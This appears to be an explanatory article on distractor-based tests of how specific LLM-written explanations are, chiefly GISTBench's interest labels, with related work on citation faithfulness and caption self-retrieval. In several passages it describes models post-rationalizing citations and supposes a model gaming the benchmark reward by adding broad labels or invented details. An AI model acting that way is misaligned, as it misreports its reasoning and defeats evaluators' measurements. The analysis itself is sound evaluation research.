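# Distractor-based specificity tests for explanations written by language models

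## What the test asks, and the terms it uses

A distractor-based specificity test measures how closely an explanation written by a language model fits the particular evidence the model cites for it. The explanation might be a description of a person's interests, a verdict on a factual claim, or an account of what one feature inside a neural network responds to. The tester mixes the cited items with others, gives them all to a second language model together with the explanation, and counts how many of the cited items the second model picks out. If the explanation would fit half of all the items, the second model has little basis for telling which ones were cited.

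An explanation can pass the more obvious check, whether the evidence supports it, and still be too generic to be informative. Suppose a model reads someone's viewing history on a short-video app, concludes that the person is interested in "Entertainment", and cites a comedy sketch, a football clip and a music video. The evidence supports the conclusion, but so would almost any three videos from almost any user's history. The label therefore tells a reader almost nothing about this person. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) uses this label to show how a model could earn high marks for supported claims that are too generic to characterise anyone.

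Overly broad labels occur in real systems. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google generates interest labels for a video platform with billions of users. When the model was given a chronological list of watched titles, its labels were often too broad; in one case it wrote "bengali tv shows". When the titles were first grouped by topic, the model named individual series instead. In a user survey, each participant saw three videos from their own history and rated how closely a label summed them up. Over 80% answered "very closely" or "extremely closely". The survey could easily miss overly broad labels, because "bengali tv shows" is a fair summary of three Bengali series and participants saw no other videos that the label might also have covered.

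Automated checks can also fail to reward specificity. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe a Meta system that shows Instagram and Facebook users an editable list of their inferred interests. To measure how well the system matches interests to past activity, a language model grades each match as "Vital" if the interest fits the fine detail of a post and "Reasonable" if it fits only the general topic. Both grades earn the same credit, which is sensible for checking whether support exists but gives a narrow label no advantage over a broad one.

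### The test in outline

Fostiropoulos and colleagues give a small example. A model has read a user's history and named one interest, "NBA Basketball Highlights", citing four videos: a game-winning dunk by LeBron James, a reel of the week's top ten plays, a recap of the conference finals and a compilation of last-second shots. The tester adds 46 videos from other users, shuffles all 50 and gives them neutral labels. A second model receives the interest, the 50 text descriptions and the number four, and has to pick the four videos most likely to have led to that interest. It gets three right.

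In this example, "NBA Basketball Highlights" is the **explanation**, a model's short statement of what a set of items shows, and the four basketball videos are its **cited evidence**. The other 46 are **distractors**, items that the explaining model did not cite for this explanation. They come from a **source pool** of 1,000 items. Evidence and distractors shuffled together form the **mixed pool**, and the model that picks from it is the **judge**. The **specificity score** is the share of cited items in the mixed pool that the judge recovers, here 3/4 or 0.75. The **chance level** is the average score of a judge that picks at random, here 8% for four picks out of 50. If the explanation were "Entertainment" instead, the judge would probably score only a little above 8%, since most of the distractors would fit that label as well as the basketball videos do.

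A **false negative** is a distractor that happens to support the explanation as well as the four cited items do. For example, if one of the 46 distractors is another user's NBA highlights reel, a judge that picks it loses a point for a sensible answer. A **hard distractor** is chosen to resemble the cited evidence without supporting the explanation. A tutorial on shooting free throws could be one, because it is about basketball but isn't an NBA highlight.

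**Specificity** is the degree to which an explanation fits its own evidence and not other items. A specificity score therefore depends on both the explanation and the pool of other items. For example, "Bengali tv shows" would stand out in a pool of videos from mostly American viewers but would be nearly useless in a pool of Bengali drama.

### GISTBench and its groundedness check

GISTBench is the most fully developed version of the test. Meta's recommendation-systems group published it in March 2026, and the name stands for "Grounded Interest Specificity with Taxonomy-Balanced Evaluation". In the benchmark, a language model infers a person's interests from a record of what that person watched, read, liked or skipped. Each prompt contains a numbered list of up to 100 entries, each with a text description of an item and the person's reaction to it. The model returns interest labels and, for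 each label, the numbers of the entries that support it. Under the prompt's instructions, labels should be specific and two to five words long, and each item may support at most two of them.

The benchmark draws on five datasets, the main one synthetic for privacy reasons. The team made each artificial user by pooling 30 days of activity from at least ten real users of a short-video platform who shared the same ten clusters of interests, shuffling it and drawing a random sample. The dataset's public page, Facebook's *GISTBench* (2026), lists 4,214,059 engagements by about 1,000 users. The other four are existing public collections: KuaiRec (short videos), Amazon Music (reviews), Goodreads (books) and MIND (news). The team left MIND out of its main results because it records only clicks and non-clicks, which are weak evidence of interests. In all five, the models work only from text, so a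 judge asked to find the basketball videos reads hashtags, titles or summaries instead of watching the footage.

Alongside the specificity test, a check of **groundedness** assesses whether the cited evidence is relevant to the explanation and sufficient to support it. In the first of its two steps, a judge, Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, looks at each cited item separately and drops any that are irrelevant to the stated interest. Without this step, a model could make its evidence look stronger by citing items that merely share a word or two with the label.

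Then the benchmark counts the user's reactions to the items that remain. An interest needs one of these:

- two deliberate positive actions, such as likes or shares
- three passive ones, typically long watches
- one deliberate action plus two passive ones

It also fails if the remaining items include more than three skips or more than two dislikes. The exact rule varies by dataset because not every dataset records every kind of reaction. Passive signals need more corroboration because a long watch may only mean that the app kept playing. Fostiropoulos and colleagues describe the numbers as design choices that other users of the benchmark can recalibrate.

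The basketball interest passes because the user liked one of the four videos and shared another. Another interest in the same worked example, "Italian Cooking Recipes", fails. The model cited videos on carbonara, fresh ravioli, knife skills and quick weeknight dinners. The user watched the first two for at least 30 seconds each and skipped the others. Two skips are within the allowance, but two watches are one short of the required three. The interest would also fail if the relevance judge dropped the knife-skills and weeknight-dinner videos as not especially Italian.

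A label can therefore be specific without being grounded, or grounded without being specific. "Italian Cooking Recipes" is fairly specific, and a judge would have little trouble finding the carbonara and ravioli videos in a mixed pool, but the user's behaviour does not establish the interest, so GISTBench reports no specificity score for it. "Entertainment" is grounded by likes on any two videos, but nearly every video is relevant to it, so the relevance judge has almost nothing to drop. The prompt includes an instruction to use specific labels, but the groundedness thresholds do not enforce it.

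### Truth, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be grounded and still be false. Guo and colleagues asked 393 Instagram and Facebook users to rate the interests Meta's system displayed to them, and about 88.5% of the 7,261 ratings were "accurate". The rejected interests are more informative here, because the system had already filtered out interests with too little supporting activity. In 41% of rejections, users had viewed the content without being interested in it. Another 29% concerned passing interests, and in 21% users reported no personal interest.

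Some of these rejected labels could be specific. For example, a parent who lends a phone to a child may build up a long history of steam-train videos. The label "Steam locomotives" would pick those videos out of a mixed pool almost perfectly, but it would be false of the parent. "Entertainment" would be true of the parent but too broad to pick out any particular videos. A label can also be true before the viewing history supports it. Meta's system lets users add an interest such as painting before they have watched any painting videos, which leaves a judge with no items to recover.

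**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, as defined in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Suppose an app recommends the week's most-watched clips to everybody and attaches the note "this clip is popular" to each. The note is faithful, but it has no specificity because it fits every other clip on the list.

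The reverse case, a specific explanation that is wrong about its own origin, is harder to spot. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, using systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany based only on its training, then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but the document played no part in producing that answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the document both supports the answer and causally influenced it.

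How often this happens is less certain. Wallat and colleagues reported that models post-rationalized up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model and a control for citations that would have occurred anyway. They copied four words from the model's own answer into a retrieved passage that it had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model moved its citation from an article on Heath Ledger to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation moved in about 14% of cases on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third and 3% on a set based on web pages. These rates measure how readily matching words attract a citation. They are weaker evidence about the original citations, some of which may have been genuine even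 though the model moved them.

Something similar could happen in GISTBench without affecting the specificity score. The prompt specifies how much evidence an interest needs, so a model could choose the label "NBA Basketball Highlights" after the first dunk video and then add three more videos to meet the requirement. A judge would recover all four just as easily, since it sees the label and the videos but not the order in which the model chose them.

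Researchers disagree about whether models' explanations of their own outputs are generally faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, consider them "questionably faithful", partly because a model has no access to the internal processes that generate its outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) presents evidence in their favour. In its experiments, other models were given a model's explanations and asked to predict its behaviour. The explanations raised predictive accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best-performing models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. These results suggest that the explanations contain some information about the model's behaviour, although they left most of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

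Jacovi and Goldberg define **plausibility** as how convincing an explanation is to people. "Entertainment" is plausible because hardly anyone would object to it. An implausible label can still be specific. "Posts with basketball hashtags" would let a judge easily identify the four NBA videos, whose descriptions contain such hashtags, but most people would find it an odd account of what somebody likes.

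Fostiropoulos and colleagues use "plausibility" in two senses. They align their specificity metric with plausibility, citing Jacovi and Goldberg, and count an interest as plausible if it is specific enough to be connected with particular content. Elsewhere in the same paper they give the usual definition, which is how convincing an explanation sounds to a human. "Entertainment" does well on the usual definition and badly on theirs. They also align "faithfulness" with groundedness, so that it refers to agreement with the user's recorded behaviour rather than the model's reasoning. Wallat and colleagues found that earlier work on citations had similarly used "faithfulness" to mean only that the cited source supports the statement.

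Jacovi and Goldberg urged researchers to be explicit about which property they evaluate. That advice applies here because a label can do well on specificity but fail on plausibility, or the reverse. GISTBench's specificity score counts the videos that a language model recovers, whereas a plausibility rating from a user study records what people find convincing.

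## Choosing the evidence and the distractors

The same explanation can score 80% in one mixed pool and 8% in another, depending on which distractors the tester chooses. GISTBench uses random distractors, which make the test fairly easy.

### How GISTBench builds a mixed pool

Fostiropoulos and colleagues build a separate mixed pool for each interest label:

1. Take up to five of the items that the model cited for the interest.
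2. Sample a source pool of 1,000 items uniformly across all users in the dataset.
3. Remove items whose topics overlap with the user's own interests.
4. Draw distractors at random from the remaining items until the mixed pool holds 50.
5. Shuffle the 50 items and give them neutral names such as "video_0".

The cap of five stops labels with long citation lists from dominating the results. GISTBench adds up the hits for labels in the same category, so without a cap a label with 40 citations would count ten times as much as a label with four.

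A pool of 50 keeps lucky guesses rare. If five of the items are cited, random picks would recover 10% of them on average, compared with half in a pool of ten. The paper's description of the method does not explain the choice of 50, but compute probably limits the pool's size. Scoring eight open-weight models took about 2.4 million of these retrieval prompts, averaging roughly 1,900 tokens (word fragments) each. Item descriptions presumably make up most of that length, so a pool of 100 would nearly double the compute needed.

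The team samples across users because a label should separate one person's videos from what everybody else watches. Their stated intuition is that a good label has high mutual information with its evidence, so knowing the label greatly reduces uncertainty about which items led to it. They choose the items by hashing, which uses a fixed rule to turn each item's identifier into a number. Repeating the procedure gives the same source pool, so two models start from the same 1,000 items.

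Uniform sampling draws more distractors from popular topics. About 10% of GISTBench's 325 interest categories account for half of the labels that models produce. A label about a popular topic like cooking will therefore tend to fit more of its distractors than an equally narrow label about soap making, unless the overlap filter removes those distractors.

Shuffling matters because language models don't read all parts of a long prompt equally well. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, gave nine models the same documents in different orders. Most models did best when the relevant documents came first. For example, Kimi K2.6 answered 84% of multi-step questions correctly when they came first and 71% when they were in the middle. If GISTBench always listed the cited items first, a judge could score well just by favouring the top of the list.

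### When the model cites the wrong items

In the first step, the team samples from everything the model cited, including any items that the relevance judge dropped in the groundedness check. The specificity judge is still supposed to find those items, so a miss may mean that the label is vague or that the model cited the wrong video for a good label.

Loosely related citations are more likely to fail the specificity test when the distractors are close to the topic. Suppose the user in the worked example had liked the carbonara and ravioli videos, so that "Italian Cooking Recipes" passed the groundedness check on those two likes. The specificity judge would still have to find all four cited videos, including the knife-skills tutorial and the quick weeknight dinners. In a random pool, it might find them by elimination, since a knife-skills tutorial could be the closest match left. In a pool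 full of cooking videos, it would probably choose another user's pizza recipe instead.

Loose citations seem fairly common. When human annotators reviewed 1,000 pairs of an interest and an item from the benchmark's outputs, one judged 79% of the items relevant, and two others judged 87% and 90% relevant. At those rates, a label with five citations has about 0.5 to 1 irrelevant items on average, so even an ideal label would often lose points. Irrelevant citations may be less common among interests that reach the specificity test, because the sample covered weak models as well as strong ones.

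A tester could separate the two causes by running the test twice, once on all citations and once on only those the relevance judge kept. If a label scores much higher the second time, the problem is probably its citations. The second score would be somewhat inflated, however, because GISTBench uses the same Llama model to judge relevance and to pick out the cited items, so the model would be picking out items it had already approved.

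### From random items to near misses

In a hypothetical example, three models each cite the same four clips of LeBron James's best plays, but one labels the interest "sports", another "basketball" and the third "LeBron James highlights". The table gives the expected score for each label against four kinds of distractor, before any filtering. The pools are invented, and the scores assume an idealised judge that recognises every video that fits the label and guesses among them.

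| Distractors | What the 46 videos contain | "Sports" | "Basketball" | "LeBron James highlights" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random videos from other users | 6 sports videos, including 1 on basketball | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Videos from the same broad topic | 46 sports videos, including 6 on basketball | 8% | 40% | 100% |
| The same user's other videos | 16 sports videos, including 12 on basketball, one of them an uncited LeBron highlight | 20% | 25% | 80% |
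| Near misses | 46 basketball videos, such as LeBron interviews and other players' highlights | 8% | 8% | 100% |

Random distractors mainly lower the scores of labels that would suit almost anyone. "Sports" loses more than half its points even though only six of the distractors are about sport. "Basketball" does nearly as well as the LeBron label, and both would score 100% if none of the distractors drawn were about basketball. A high score against random distractors is good evidence that a label is narrower than "Entertainment", but weak evidence that it is as precise as it could be.

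Random distractors can also let false labels pass the test. Suppose a model wrote "LeBron James interviews" for the four highlight clips. A judge would probably still pick those clips, since nothing else in the pool involves LeBron James.

Distractors from the same broad topic help identify labels that name a subject without saying what the person likes about it. The result depends on how broadly the tester defines the topic. GISTBench already sorts interests into 35 domains and 325 categories, including Basketball. For each item in the source pool, it also records the interests that models have cited it for. A tester could use these records to draw distractors from the whole domain or just the category. If all 46 distractors were about basketball, the score for "basketball" would fall from 40% to 8%.

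Using the same user's other videos as distractors tests whether a label describes this group of videos or just the person in general. If someone mostly watches basketball, the label "basketball" is accurate but too broad to separate the four LeBron clips from the rest of the history. That separation matters if the label is meant to explain one recommendation or distinguish one interest from another.

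However, the user's history may contain more LeBron highlights that the model never cited. In the table, one such clip lowers the best label's score by 20 points. This would happen often in GISTBench, because a model receives at most 100 entries at a time. The synthetic dataset needed about 47 prompts per user, so a model that cites four clips from one batch cannot cite similar clips from the others. A tester who wanted same-user distractors would do better to draw them from the same batch as the cited clips, and would still need to check for similar clips that the model did not cite.

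Near misses, or hard distractors, reveal missing and incorrect details in an explanation. The pool in the last row contains real LeBron interviews, so a judge given the false label "LeBron James interviews" would pick those and miss the highlight clips. The correct label still scores 100% only because the idealised judge reads carefully. A real judge that looked for LeBron's name and ignored "highlights" would do worse.

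To compare the three labels fairly, the tester has to build the near misses around the evidence and use the same pool for every label. If the tester wrote separate near misses for each label, the ones for "sports" would be things like chess tournaments and trainer adverts. The judge could easily reject these, so "sports" might score 100%. That score would show that "sports" has clear boundaries, but not that it is specific.

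### Writing hard distractors

A tester can find random and same-topic distractors in any large dataset, but may have to write near misses. Two benchmarks from 2026 use language models to write them. Both benchmarks test question-answering systems rather than explanations, so their methods apply here more readily than their scores.

*UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tests whether chat assistants can use information from a long history of conversations. To create distractors, a model reads a relevant conversation and proposes other settings in which five to ten of the same keywords could occur. It then writes full conversations in those settings. Its instructions require the shared words to appear naturally and the new subject to be obvious, and they forbid copying or contradicting anything in the original.

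In one example, a runner asks the assistant to review how their body responded as their long runs increased. The distractor also mentions a "2.5-hour run" and plans for the next long test, but it is about a robotic rover's navigation system and doesn't mention the runner's calf cramps or stomach trouble.

Yao and colleagues use a different approach in their benchmark, DelegSearchBench, which has 429 questions about real documents. GPT-5.2 writes the questions and answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the distractors, so that the questions and distractors don't both reflect one model's habits. Each distractor must differ from the evidence on a point that the question specifies. For example, one question asks about the 2018 version of a carbon-accounting standard, and a document about the 2006 version is valid because the question gives the year. For a question about how many teams FIFA says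 qualified for the 2026 World Cup, a sports blog with the wrong number is valid, but a blog post about ticket sales isn't, because it isn't about the number of teams or who reported it.

The model also records which fact it changed and how a careful reader could detect the change. Other models then check the distractors and discard those that are obviously irrelevant or impossible to reject from the visible text. Three annotators, who could not see the records, audited 100 questions that had passed these checks. A majority judged the distractors valid for 96 of the questions. This is encouraging for generating near misses automatically, although the audit didn't measure how many good distractors the checks discarded.

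The two methods would produce different distractors for the LeBron clips. A tester following UTILMEM might write a description of a quiz show that mentions "highlights" and a "buzzer beater". This would expose a judge that only matches words, but it would do little to separate the labels because it fits none of them. A tester following DelegSearchBench might instead use a reel of Stephen Curry's best plays. The reel fits "sports" and "basketball" but not "LeBron James highlights", so it shows that the broader labels leave out which player is in the clips.

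DelegSearchBench's rule that every distractor must conflict with the question needs some adjustment for testing explanations. The rule works for questions because they are precise, but an explanation can be vague. If the explanation is "basketball", a tester who kept only the distractors that conflict with it would have to throw out the Curry reel. The tester could instead require each distractor to differ from the evidence on a point that a good explanation should specify. Someone would then have to decide which points those are, a decision that random sampling avoids.

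Qing and colleagues also measured how much more harm similar distractors do than unrelated ones. They gave three Qwen models all the relevant conversations and added increasing numbers of distractors. Two judge models scored each answer relative to one written from the relevant conversations alone, which counted as 100. With ten similar distractors, the smallest model scored 48.2 and the largest 63.1, which was 18.6 and 8.2 points lower than with ten unrelated ones. About two similar distractors lowered the score by a quarter. With 40 distractors, however, the type made little difference for the largest model, which scored 57.2 with similar ones and roughly 57 to 60 with unrelated ones.

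If explanation tests behave the same way, a few near misses in a pool of 50 might be enough, and the tester wouldn't need to write 46 of them. But the drop in scores is also a warning, because a judge model's mistakes in a specificity test count against the explanation, whereas in UTILMEM the question is clear and any failure is the answering system's. As a control, the tester could give the judge a careful, human-written label for the same evidence. If that label also fails, the problem is probably the pool or the judge.

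### Captions among look-alike images

The most direct evidence on how distractors change scores comes from image captioning, where researchers have used a similar test for years. In **self-retrieval**, a program reads a caption and has to pick the image that the caption describes from a set. *Show, Tell and Discriminate*, a 2018 paper, used this test to train captioning models. In its example, a caption that mentions a woman's blue dress, the beach and her black dog should match its own photo better than other photos. Unlike GISTBench, self-retrieval has only one correct item per set.

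Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, ran the test with sets of 100 photos from COCO, a standard collection with captions written by people. Human captions identified the right photo 76.3% of the time, and captions from the model ClipCap did so 74.2% of the time. The team then trained ClipCap to write captions that would distinguish a photo from 99 random others, and its score rose to 84.8%.

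Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi (2024), in *No Detail Left Behind*, argued that random distractors make the test too easy because they often differ from the target image in their main object or setting. They searched 10,000 COCO photos for small groups that looked alike, then checked the groups by hand and kept those that called for a detailed caption. This left 254 of the 680 candidate groups of three. They tested the original human captions and a richer set, which a language model wrote by merging several human captions of each photo and adding details from an image-reading model.

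| | 99 random distractors | 2 look-alikes | 4 look-alikes | 6 look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 1% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 14.3% |
| Human captions | 80.9% | 51.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Richer captions | 91.3% | 57.5% | 48.1% | 49.1% |

Human captions did much worse against two look-alikes than against 99 random photos, even though a random guess was 33 times more likely to succeed against the look-alikes. The richer captions did better in every column, so both kinds of distractor gave the same ranking here. But a score of 91.3% against random photos would have been very misleading about how much detail the captions contained.

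Gains against random distractors also carried over only partly to look-alike ones. Dessì and colleagues' training raised ClipCap's score by 10.6 points against random COCO photos, but Gaur and colleagues found the trained model only 2.5 to 5.8 points ahead of ClipCap on the look-alike groups. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can learn to beat random distractors without learning to describe much fine detail.

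Some of the drop probably comes from the program that does the matching. Gaur and colleagues used CLIP both to match captions to photos and to find the look-alikes. CLIP is a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers and treats similar lists as a match. The groups therefore consist of photos that are hard for CLIP to distinguish, and a person might have matched some of the same captions correctly. A tester who uses one language model both to choose similar distractors and to act as judge would have the same problem.

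Tests with people provide some evidence that self-retrieval measures how well a caption helps people identify an image. On a collection of web images, Dessì and colleagues found that their trained model's captions helped people pick the right image more than the original captions did. For one image, the original caption was "digital art selected for the #" and the model's was "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". In *Group-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Memory Difference Encoding and Attention* (2025), twenty participants used captions to pick the right one from groups of similar images. The results agreed with the paper's automatic measures of distinctiveness.

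Captions can also become less accurate as they become more distinctive. Gaur and colleagues found that training on self-retrieval tended to make captions less faithful to the human descriptions and sometimes led models to invent details. Fostiropoulos and colleagues propose using GISTBench's scores as a training reward, so the same could happen to interest labels. A model might learn to add a player's name because names make videos easy to find, whether or not the user cares about that player.

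Similar images can be told apart when their descriptions are good enough. DOCCI is a set of 14,847 images with detailed human descriptions, including images chosen to differ only slightly in pose, background or action. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) cites a system, trained partly on DOCCI, that ranked the right image first 84.6% of the time. The same paper gives three examples from COCO, which has shorter captions, where a program picked a photo that the caption also described well, but the test counted the choice as an error.

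## Near-duplicate distractors and how to filter them

With interest labels, as with those COCO captions, the test can count a sensible pick as an error. Suppose a model reads a British user's history, writes the label "football" and cites five match clips. One of the distractors is another user's clip of a winning goal, which a model had cited for "soccer". That clip also fits "football", so it is a false negative, and a judge that picks it loses a point even though the label isn't at fault.

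### What false negatives cost

Suppose the mixed pool contains n cited items and k distractors indistinguishable from them. Even with a perfect explanation, the judge can only narrow the pool to these n + k items and guess which n are cited. It picks each cited item with probability n/(n + k), so the expected score is also n/(n + k).

With five cited items, one look-alike lowers this ceiling to 0.83 and three lower it to 0.63. The ceiling falls further for labels with fewer citations. For example, GISTBench accepts an interest backed by only two liked videos, and one look-alike would lower that label's ceiling to 0.67.

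Without a filter, scores would fall most for precise labels about popular topics. If 20 of the 1,000 items in the source pool resemble the five cited ones, a mixed pool contains 0.9 look-alikes on average and a perfect label scores about 87%. If 100 items resemble them, it scores about 55%.

The same formula also produces low scores for vague labels, as it should. "Sports" scored 40% for the four LeBron James clips in the random pool because the judge had to guess among ten sports videos. A tennis video fits the label "sports" as well as the LeBron clips do, but only because the label is so broad, and it looks nothing like the cited clips. A tester who looks only at the label would wrongly call it a false negative. A good filter has to remove distractors that resemble the evidence and keep those that merely fit a vague label.

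### GISTBench's overlap filter

GISTBench filters potential distractors by comparing interest labels with other interest labels. For each item in the source pool, Fostiropoulos and colleagues record every interest the item has been used as evidence for, across all users. They then ask a language model which items have recorded interests that overlap in meaning with the tested user's interests (as "soccer" does with "football"), and remove those items.

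The filter checks all of the user's interests at once. If a user has the labels "NBA Basketball Highlights" and "Italian Cooking Recipes", the filter removes the cooking videos from the basketball label's pool too. They would have been harmless there, but checking all the interests together saves a lot of compute. Each filter prompt contains the whole source pool and averages about 69,000 tokens. The team ran 38,977 of these prompts. Running a separate filter prompt for each of the 2.4 million retrieval prompts would have used about 166 billion tokens, 15 times as many as the whole scoring stage.

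The user's "interests" here are the ones the model under evaluation predicts, so each model gets its own filtered pool. The benchmark samples at most 1,000 users from each of five datasets, so a filter shared between models would need no more than 5,000 prompts. The benchmark uses nearly eight times that many for eight models, which supports this reading.

Two models can therefore have different distractors even when they share a source pool. A model that names more interests usually has more items removed from its pool. GPT-OSS-120B produced 86,848 interests and DeepSeek-R1 produced 35,550, so GPT-OSS-120B's pools may have been somewhat easier.

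Items that no model has ever cited have no recorded interests to compare, so under the published rule they would apparently stay in the pool, even if one of them were an NBA highlights reel. Such items are probably common. The synthetic dataset that Fostiropoulos and colleagues released has about 4,200 engagements per user, and in one experiment GPT-OSS-120B named 92 interests at the standard prompt length. If that is the number per user and each interest has five citations, the cited items would make up only about a tenth of a user's history. Citations by other models or from other users' histories may cover some of the rest.

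The filter might catch uncited items if its prompt also includes their descriptions. Its prompts average about 69 tokens per item, compared with fewer than 40 in the retrieval prompts, which do include descriptions. That is enough for both a description and a list of interests, but a long list of recorded interests could be the same length on its own. The paper doesn't print the filter's prompt, so it's unclear whether descriptions are included.

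### How a vague label can escape the test

Because the filter relies on the model's own labels, a vague label can remove the very distractors that would have exposed it.

In the earlier example of the four LeBron James clips, the six sports videos among the 46 distractors could be four on tennis and golf, a free-throw tutorial, and another user's reel of LeBron highlights. The same idealised judge would then score 80% on average with the label "LeBron James highlights" and 40% with "sports".

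Suppose the filter removes every video that overlaps with the predicted interest and replaces it with an unrelated one. For the LeBron label, it removes the other user's reel, and the score rises to 100%, as it should. For "sports", it removes all six videos, and the score also rises to 100%. Filtering has erased the precise label's 40-point lead over the vague one. Even "entertainment" could score as well if the filter left only videos on topics like tax advice and knitting patterns.

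A broad label could also help the user's other labels. If the model predicts "sports" alongside "basketball", the filter removes the sports videos from both pools. If the benchmark's scores were used as a training reward, as the team proposes, a model could learn to add a few broad labels to each user's list. These would be easy to ground because almost any two liked videos in the area would support them.

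The problem is much smaller if the filter applies "overlap" narrowly. Football and soccer are two names for one sport, whereas tennis is one of many sports. A filter that removed only near-synonyms of "sports", such as "athletics", would keep the tennis and golf videos, and "sports" would still score about 40%. A filter that removed three of the six sports videos would raise the score to 57%. The penalty for vagueness therefore depends heavily on how broadly a language model applies the word "overlap".

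The filter's answers average about 310 tokens, which hints at how strict it is. If they list the items to remove, an average answer has room for at most about 150 identifiers, or 15% of the source pool, across all of a user's interests. That would suggest a fairly narrow filter. However, the paper also calls this step "shortlisting", so the answers might list the items to keep, in which case the filter would be extremely strict. Filtering could also be much heavier than average for the few users with very broad labels.

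GISTBench limits this problem in two other ways. The prompt asks for specific interests of two to five words, which rules out "sports", though a model could still write "popular sports videos". And if uncited items pass through the filter, some of them will be sports videos that can still show a label is vague, so the gap that lets false negatives through would also make the filter less circular.

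To measure how serious the problem is, the tester could replace each label with the name of its category and then its broader domain, keeping the evidence the same and rerunning the filter each time. "NBA Basketball Highlights" would become "Basketball" and then "Sports". If scores barely fell, the filter would be keeping the test from detecting vague labels. Scoring the same labels against unfiltered pools would show how much of each score comes from the filter. Publishing how many items the filter removes for each user would be an easier first step.

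### Redundant evidence in long documents

The GISTBench paper doesn't report how many false negatives survive its filter. The closest measurement comes from tests in which a system answers a question about a long document and points to the evidence. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the same fact appears in several places but the answer key lists only some of them.

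One example question is about voters who thought a campaign had more mudslinging than earlier ones, and the system has to find the peak percentage. The answer key cites a chart on page 7 that gives the figure, 92%. The same figure also appears in the text on page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. A system that cites page 34 has found good evidence, but the benchmark marks it wrong.

The team examined 420 questions from two benchmarks, MMLongBench-Doc and MMDocRAG. They counted a passage, table or chart as a strict copy only if it established the same fact by itself, with the same value. Claude annotated the questions, and two people independently checked 60 of them.

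In the main MMLongBench-Doc sample, 19.5% of questions had a strict copy outside the answer key. In MMDocRAG, where each question comes with 15 candidates that a search system selected as relevant, the figure was 28%. The human check suggested that the true rates were higher, roughly a third for both benchmarks, but this estimate is based on only 15 supposedly copy-free questions from each. Copies were most common in repetitive documents, affecting 14 of 26 questions about financial reports but only 4% of those about tutorial slides.

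Yuan and colleagues then rescored existing systems, giving credit for copies. On the 46 questions with a copy on another page, four page-search programs were credited with ranking the right evidence first 13 to 24 percentage points more often than under the original scoring. On MMDocRAG, the new scoring reversed the order of 11.4% of the pairs among 65 of the better-performing systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, while a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th.

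Many of these changes come from differences in how many items each system cites. The answer key often listed several copies of one fact, and the original scoring required systems to cite them all. That favoured systems that cited about five items per question over ones that found a single sufficient passage. GISTBench's judge always picks a fixed number of items, so picking more can't raise the score, and the 11.4% figure doesn't apply directly. But the study shows that false negatives can affect some systems much more than others. In GISTBench, the models at risk would be those that write precise labels about popular topics.

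### Other ways to handle look-alikes

The table shows the results of several approaches on the pool with the six sports videos, using the same idealised judge. In each case, the tester replaces any removed video with one unrelated to sports.

| Treatment of the distractors | "Sports" | "LeBron James highlights" |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 40% | 80% |
| Remove everything that fits the label under test | 100% | 100% |
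| Remove only near-synonyms of the label under test | 40% | 100% |
| Remove look-alikes of the cited clips | 44% | 100% |
| Keep look-alikes of the cited clips and count them as correct | 50% | 100% |

The simplest filter deletes exact copies, which are distractors with the same identifier or description as a cited item. This is easy and worth doing, because a popular video can appear in many users' histories. But it would miss near-duplicates, such as another user's LeBron reel with a different title.

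Embeddings, the lists of numbers that models like CLIP use to compare items, can catch some of these cases. The tester removes any distractor whose embedding is too close to that of a cited item. This filter doesn't use the label, so a vague label can't influence it. The cutoff is difficult to choose, because removing only very close matches would leave reworded duplicates in the pool, while removing more distant ones would also exclude reels of other basketball players, which are needed to show that "basketball" is less precise than "LeBron James highlights".

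Matching words is less reliable. When Yuan and colleagues looked for supporting evidence by matching numbers and quoted phrases, only 21% of the matches were correct. A figure such as "41%" can appear many times in a report with unrelated meanings. In a separate experiment, the team used a model to check possible copies before accepting them. Precision, the share of accepted pages that contained a copy, rose from 25% to 50%, but the share of known copies found fell from 88% to 47%. Some of the apparent errors were copies that the original annotation had missed, and correcting for these raised precision to 68% and the share of copies found to 55%.

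A tester could also check whether each distractor supports the label. People agree well on this question. Fostiropoulos and colleagues had four annotators judge 1,000 pairs of an interest and an item, and all four gave the same answer for 94% of them. However, removing every distractor that supports the label would make the test fully circular, because any label would then score 100% with an ideal judge.

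These checks would be more useful for counting the distractors that fit a label than for filtering them out. In the example, six of the 46 distractors (13%) fit "sports" and one (2%) fits "LeBron James highlights". Those percentages measure how broad each label is without a retrieval task. Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues took a similar approach to question answering in *GaRAGe*, where people annotated every retrieved passage, over 35,000 for 2,366 questions. Checking every distractor in GISTBench's 2.4 million mixed pools would take more than 100 million judgements, so a tester would have to work from a sample.

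Another option is to filter against a fixed reference label. A person, or a model that isn't under evaluation, describes the cited clips as carefully as possible, and the filter removes distractors that match this description. If the reference is "LeBron James highlights", the filter removes the other user's reel but keeps the tennis, golf and free-throw videos, so the label "sports" is still penalized for matching them. Every label for those four clips is then tested against the same pool.

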